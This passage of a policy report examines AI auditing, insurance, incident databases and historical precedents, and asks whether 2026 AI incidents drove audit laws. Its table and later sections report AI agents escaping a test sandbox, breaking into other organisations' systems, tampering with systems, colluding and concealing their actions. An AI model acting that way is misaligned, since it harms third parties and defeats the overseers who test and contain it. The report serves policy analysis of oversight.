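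The narrower rule would probably create strong demand for thorough audits, but only of very few companies. It could also stop a developer from operating if nobody would insure it, which is why Trout wants a mutual or pool ready to sell the cover. The rule would achieve little without liability, because a developer that victims cannot successfully sue has little liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to California's AI policy working group, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

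CSIS proposes a federal *backstop*, a promise that the government will pay losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after electricity companies refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The act clarified who was liable for an accident, required operators to insure, and had the government cover losses above the limit of private insurance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI and introduce it in stages.

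The government would probably have to help after an AI catastrophe even if it hadn't promised to. An explicit promise lets it charge a fee and set conditions, which could include independent audits. But if the fee is too low or the conditions are weak, taxpayers will subsidise the risks that developers take.

### Records of what goes wrong

Every participant in this debate wants better records of AI failures. CSIS proposes an incident database at NIST, modelled on the system through which people in aviation report safety problems to NASA. It considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on. The other three are the backstop, licensing for independent verification organisations, and a working group of federal and state officials to deal with AI exclusions before they become standard.

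Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. American anaesthetists and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims to find out what was killing patients, and doctors who adopted the resulting advice paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also spread in those years, so the project was not the only cause. Still, it identified specific mistakes, and the discounts gave doctors a financial reason to avoid them. A similar database of AI claims would let an auditor test a retailer's AI refund agent for failures that had already cost other retailers money.

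Trout and colleagues expect that governments will have to require some disclosure, because no developer wants to publicise a near miss. The history of cyber insurance supports them. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, but Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on officials who assumed that insurers would collect the data.

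### The AI insurance stack

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines many of these ideas in an eight-part plan called the AI insurance stack. It has more than 30 authors, including staff of AIUC, insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the lead author, Trout, necessarily endorses every claim.

| Part | What the plan proposes |
|---|---|
| Incident data | A shared database of failures and near misses |
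| Catastrophe research | Models of how one failure could hit many customers at once |
| Standards | Detailed minimum requirements that auditors can check |
| Contracts | Common wording for what policies cover and exclude |
| Choosing customers | Audits, performance tests and simulated attacks as well as questionnaires |
| Pricing | Premiums based on test results, safeguards and use |
| Monitoring | Repeated checks and advice while a policy is in force |
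| Incidents and claims | Specialists who stop a faulty agent and investigate the cause |

One paper claims that companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. CSIS puts the highest limits on today's specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a $2 billion limit would be at least 40 times as high. The claim depends on insurers sharing data, agreeing on standards and wording, and being able to make a profit at prices customers will pay. It also depends on reinsurers pressing insurers to keep to minimum requirements.

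Those conditions will be hard to meet in four years. The authors say competition is the main obstacle, because an insurer with private claims data can price risks that its rivals cannot. American law already lets insurers pool such data, yet major cyber insurers did not form a company to do so until 2021. The authors hope AI insurers will move faster because AI data goes out of date in months, so insurers gain less by hoarding it.

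Policies with larger limits might also exclude the loss that many businesses fear most. To control correlated losses, the plan recommends that insurers exclude, for now, failures that begin with the developer of the underlying model. A retailer with $2 billion of cover could then receive nothing if a faulty model update made its agent pay out wrong refunds.

Under the plan, auditors would be busy at first because insurers would want a full audit every year and new tests about every quarter, with time for customers to fix problems before a second check. Later, cloud companies and model developers would send insurers data on which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on and what its agents do. This would make cover affordable for many smaller companies, and insurers would reserve full audits mainly for risky or unusual systems. Much of the evidence would then come from the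 companies that supply the models, which have an interest in those models looking safe.

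## Whether auditing organises before failures or after them

So far, AI auditing has organised mostly before a major failure. ISO/IEC 42001, the first British accreditation of a certifier and the Illinois audit law all existed by 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Older fields have a more mixed record. Accountants formed professional bodies long before most companies needed an audit, but many of their strictest rules followed scandals. American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants only after a reactor accident.

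### Telling the two patterns apart

A field organises *proactively* if standards, credentials and duties exist before a failure large enough to force people to create them, and *reactively* if they follow one. These often arrive at different times, so it makes more sense to classify each separately than to classify the whole field.

A law that passes a month after an accident may have been in preparation for years, so dates alone don't show whether a failure prompted a rule. It helps to know whether the failure was public when the rule-makers acted, and whether they gave it as a reason. Their stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since news of a failure can change votes even if nobody mentions it in a speech.

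An audit law can also pass long before anyone has to comply with it. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but developers don't have to hire auditors until 2028. A serious AI accident in 2027 would come after the law passed but before it required any audits.

### How financial auditing developed

Accountants in Edinburgh obtained a royal charter in 1854, and those in England and Wales in 1880, before Britain made audits compulsory for limited companies in general in 1900. This history is mostly proactive, but Britain did react to a failure in 1879, when it required audits for some banks the year after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed.

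American companies bought audits before the law generally required them, often because lenders wanted them. F. Donald Coster, who ran the drug company McKesson & Robbins, first hired the accountants Price, Waterhouse in 1925 and used their audits to win respectable bankers' support, according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*. The general requirement came only after the 1929 stock market crash and the 1932 discovery of a huge fraud at Kreuger & Toll, a Swedish company that had sold securities to many Americans. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies to publish audited accounts before selling securities to the public.

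Congress considered creating a corps of government auditors but gave the work to private accountants. This was realistic because states had been licensing accountants since 1896. Without an existing profession, Congress would have had to build one or wait for one to form.

The profession's methods were weaker than its credentials. In December 1938 the public learned that Coster was really a swindler called Philip Musica, and that McKesson's crude drug trade was largely imaginary. The accounts included about $10 million of stock that did not exist and overstated what customers owed by more than $8 million. Auditors generally did not watch anyone count a client's stock, and Musica's paperwork was convincing. Time's *After McKesson's* noted that the country's 17,000 certified accountants had passed rigorous exams, yet their work was "virtually unregulated by law".

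*McKesson & Robbins (1938)*, by Henselmann and Hofmann, quotes a 1939 editorial saying that the scandal "shocked the accountancy profession into breathlessness". The American Institute of Accountants responded quickly. Its council adopted new procedures on 9 May 1939, about five months after the scandal broke, and its annual meeting approved a modified version in September. *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939) covers the examination of stock and customers' debts, the appointment of auditors and the form of their reports. The federal securities regulator published its own findings a year later.

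The fraud survived years of audits by a leading firm, even though auditors had organised early. But because they had, somebody had the authority to change the procedures once the fraud came to light, and thousands of trained people could apply the new ones.

It may also have delayed outside supervision. By the end of the century, American audit firms were reviewing one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review around the time Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Less than eight months later, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies and can punish them. Supervision independent of the profession came almost 70 years after audits became mandatory, and only after a failure.

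### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was more clearly formed in response to a failure. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence and called for accredited training institutions for plant operators, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The heads of the electricity companies concluded that they could deal with regulators and improve their plants better together than separately, and they founded the institute by the end of the year, according to Reliabilityweb. It audits every American reactor, partly by sending operators to examine plants similar to their own, according to NEI's *40 Years After Three Mile Island*. NEI is the industry's trade association, so its praise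 for the results should be treated with some caution.

The institute could start quickly because the skills already existed. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, and the US Navy had been training reactor crews for 25 years. Organising late is less of a problem for a field that can draw experts from elsewhere. AI auditing would mostly have to draw them from the developers it audits, which would create conflicts of interest.

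One country's failure also did not persuade everyone. The World Association of Nuclear Operators formed only after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

### The sequence for AI

The table sets the main steps in AI auditing beside the best-known failures of AI agents in tests.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | CDEI publishes its plan for AI assurance in the UK | Plan |
| December 2021 | New York City's hiring audit requirement becomes law | Duty |
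| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included audits | Rejected duty |
| February 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 813 | Proposed credential |
| July 2025 | ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers | Standard |
| November 2025 | BSI announces its UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Credential |
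| April 2026 | Anthropic discloses that a model escaped a restricted test environment | Incident |
| May 2026 | Illinois legislators pass SB 315 | Duty |
| June 2026 | The UK's AI Assurance Consortium launches | Preparation for a profession |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Duty |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Incident |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations' systems | Incident |
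| 4 August 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own test | Incident |
| 9 September 2026 | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Credential and register |
| October 2026 | The EU lists its first harmonised standard for the AI Act | Standard |

CDEI published its plan for an AI auditing profession in Britain almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. The plan named six priorities, including demand, standards, professional skills and regulation.

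New York's law is a less clear example because the city was acting on a known kind of harm. By 2018 the press had reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that penalised women's CVs. For the most capable models, however, auditing is clearly being organised before failures, at least on paper. By December 2026 companies could be certified for managing AI and one state had passed a law requiring audits, but no professional body could stop a bad AI auditor from working, and few standards limited how a product may behave. Credentials and product standards could still come only after failures.

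### Whether the incidents caused the laws

The July disclosures cannot have caused the Illinois law. Its sponsors announced the bill on 13 May 2026, the Senate passed it 52–5 the following week, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. The governor signed it 15 days before OpenAI's disclosure, which Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

Some of the failures had already happened by then, but nobody had found them, so legislators could not have been reacting to them. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic began the review that found them on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

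They could have reacted to the April disclosure. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its Claude Mythos Preview model to try to escape a restricted test environment, and the model succeeded and then did more than the testers expected. That month, the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the model's dangers (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

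This probably made Illinois legislators more receptive. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) mentions in its account of the debate that Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful to release. It also reports testimony from Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants AI regulation, that three leading companies had found their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. But these were warnings about what models could do, and the bill closely followed Californian and New York laws from 2025.

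The bill's supporters mostly gave other reasons. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that legislators wanted to fill a gap left by federal inaction. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor repeated this complaint at the signing. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the state could not treat AI as lightly as it had treated social media. In that sense Illinois was reacting to a failure, but one involving social media rather than AI.

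The existence of auditors also helped keep the audit requirement in the bill. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Schweikert (2026) reports that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said legislators kept it after research found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accountancy firms that could do the work. Didech may have overestimated how many of these firms understand frontier models, but his explanation is direct evidence that a legal duty can be easier to pass when auditors organise early.

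The incidents could have had more influence in California. They did not cause SB 813, which dates from February 2025 and passed the state Senate 31–7 in January 2026. But the final votes took place on 30 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. Four days before those votes, OpenAI published a fuller report, which said some agents had worked together, tampered with company systems and tried to conceal their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate approved the changes 39–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

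The incidents may explain why the Senate's seven "no" votes had disappeared since January, but the bill had also become cheaper in August, when legislators removed a proposed state commission that officials expected to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Support didn't seem to surge in the Assembly's committees, where one backed the bill 11–2 before the disclosures and another backed it 11–3 afterwards.

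Official explanations of SB 813 offer little evidence that the incidents led to its passage. The Assembly's analysis of 26 August, which CalMatters reproduces, argues that outsiders cannot easily test AI systems whose design is a trade secret, and it does not name the July break-ins. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, cites federal inaction and a 2025 recommendation from the governor's expert panel. MLex (2026) connects the law with the incidents, suggesting that policymakers no longer want companies to grade themselves. The incidents probably made it easier to vote for SB 813, but the bill had already passed one chamber by 24 votes and might well have become law without them.

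### The reaction in Washington

Six House members from both parties reacted to the incidents much more directly. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, they proposed a bill for independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a news report republished by Representative Ted Lieu's office. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and fines could reach $20 million a day. Lieu and a Republican colleague also proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems.

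Much of the audit bill was probably drafted before the disclosure, since few people can write detailed thresholds and penalties in two days. A failure can bring forward a proposal that was already written, but it does not guarantee that the proposal passes. MLex reported that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July with an audit requirement, had not advanced by 10 September.

On 10 August, 29 members of Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs of the Hugging Face incident, and a smaller group wrote to Anthropic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. OpenAI replied but did not release the logs, and Representative Casar's office called the reply insufficient.

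On 4 September, Didech, whose audit law had already passed, joined legislators from California and New York in calling the incident "a warning shot to us all". They asked AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Didech had supported his law for other reasons, and he treated the incident as a reason to go further.

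### What existing evaluators could do

METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it. METR could work this quickly because it already had staff who knew how to study AI agents and a working relationship with OpenAI, whereas a new organisation would probably still have been hiring.

The investigation also depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the break-in. After the McKesson fraud, by contrast, a federal regulator could order hearings and question the auditors. AI has capable investigators, but no comparable body that can require companies to show them everything.

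Some of the failures also involved outside evaluators, who exist to find dangers but did not always contain the models they were testing. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a mistake in the set-up of another organisation's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the limits of one of the institute's tests, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

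Accountants fixed a comparable gap in their procedures within five months. AI evaluators have no institute whose rules bind all of them, so each has to decide for itself how to isolate a test. A professional body could usefully require members to check that a test environment is sealed before a dangerous test begins, without waiting for agreement on a full exam for AI auditors.

### The case for acting early

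Auditing skills take years to build. Suppose an accident leads Congress to require audits of 20 companies within a year, and each audit needs six specialists. If only 40 specialists exist and each trains one newcomer in that time, 80 people will be available for 120 jobs. Companies will have to hire unqualified auditors, or Congress will have to postpone the audits. The nuclear industry avoided this problem with help from the navy, but AI auditing has no obvious equivalent.

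Rules written in a hurry also tend to last. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance that was supposed to end in 2005, but it has kept renewing it. The law passed after Enron required auditors to report on companies' internal financial controls. This was expensive for small companies, but Congress did not permanently exempt the smallest ones until 2010.

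A useful part of a reactive system can arrive very late. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. Carpenter and colleagues consider this exercise the programme's most important lesson for AI, but note that it began only in 2016. They propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, and point out that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. The scenarios could also help auditors decide which dangers to test for before a first disaster.

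The best argument for waiting is that a failure gives legislators power they lack in calm times. New York dropped its audit requirement during negotiations with industry. Illinois kept one, but caps fines at $3 million per violation, while the House bill proposed after the Hugging Face incident would allow $20 million a day. Someone who wants strict audits might therefore prefer to wait for public anger. But the House bill is only a proposal, and by September public concern had not moved the FRONTIER Act forward. Legislators can also tighten early rules after a failure, and can do so faster if auditors and records already exist.

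### The case for waiting

An early standard may make a weak test permanent. Schweikert reports that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab supported the Illinois bill but worried that its modest requirements could become the long-term norm. California's governor made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He said that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. That objection is stronger now that developers train models more efficiently.

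The history of accounting suggests a way to reduce this risk. In 1939 accountants changed how they checked stock without changing who could be an accountant. Legislators could likewise set early rules for matters that change slowly, such as auditors' independence, record-keeping and right to see evidence, and leave the tests to a body that must revise them regularly. Someone would still have to be willing to drop an old test after companies had spent money on passing it.

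Some early standards age well. An engineer at Volvo designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent. Britain required belts in new cars from 1965 and made drivers wear them from 1983, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. The design lasted because it worked, and crash tests could show that it did. AI auditors rarely have as clear a measure of success.

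Early rules may also protect whoever is already in the market. Groves and colleagues interviewed people in AI assurance, and several suggested that their own organisations were best placed to lead the writing of standards. Anthropic helped shape the amendments to the Illinois bill, which decided, among other things, who could audit companies like Anthropic. Its suggestions may have been good, since an early draft specified so little about auditors' qualifications that the Senate's Republican leader thought his neighbour could do the job. But a company with that much influence over the rules has an advantage over later rivals.

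Early rules can also shut out new audit firms. If a state accepts only auditors with a record of similar work, the few organisations that have already examined frontier models will get most of the contracts. The state could avoid this by letting newcomers qualify through supervised work on another firm's audits, much as trainee accountants do.
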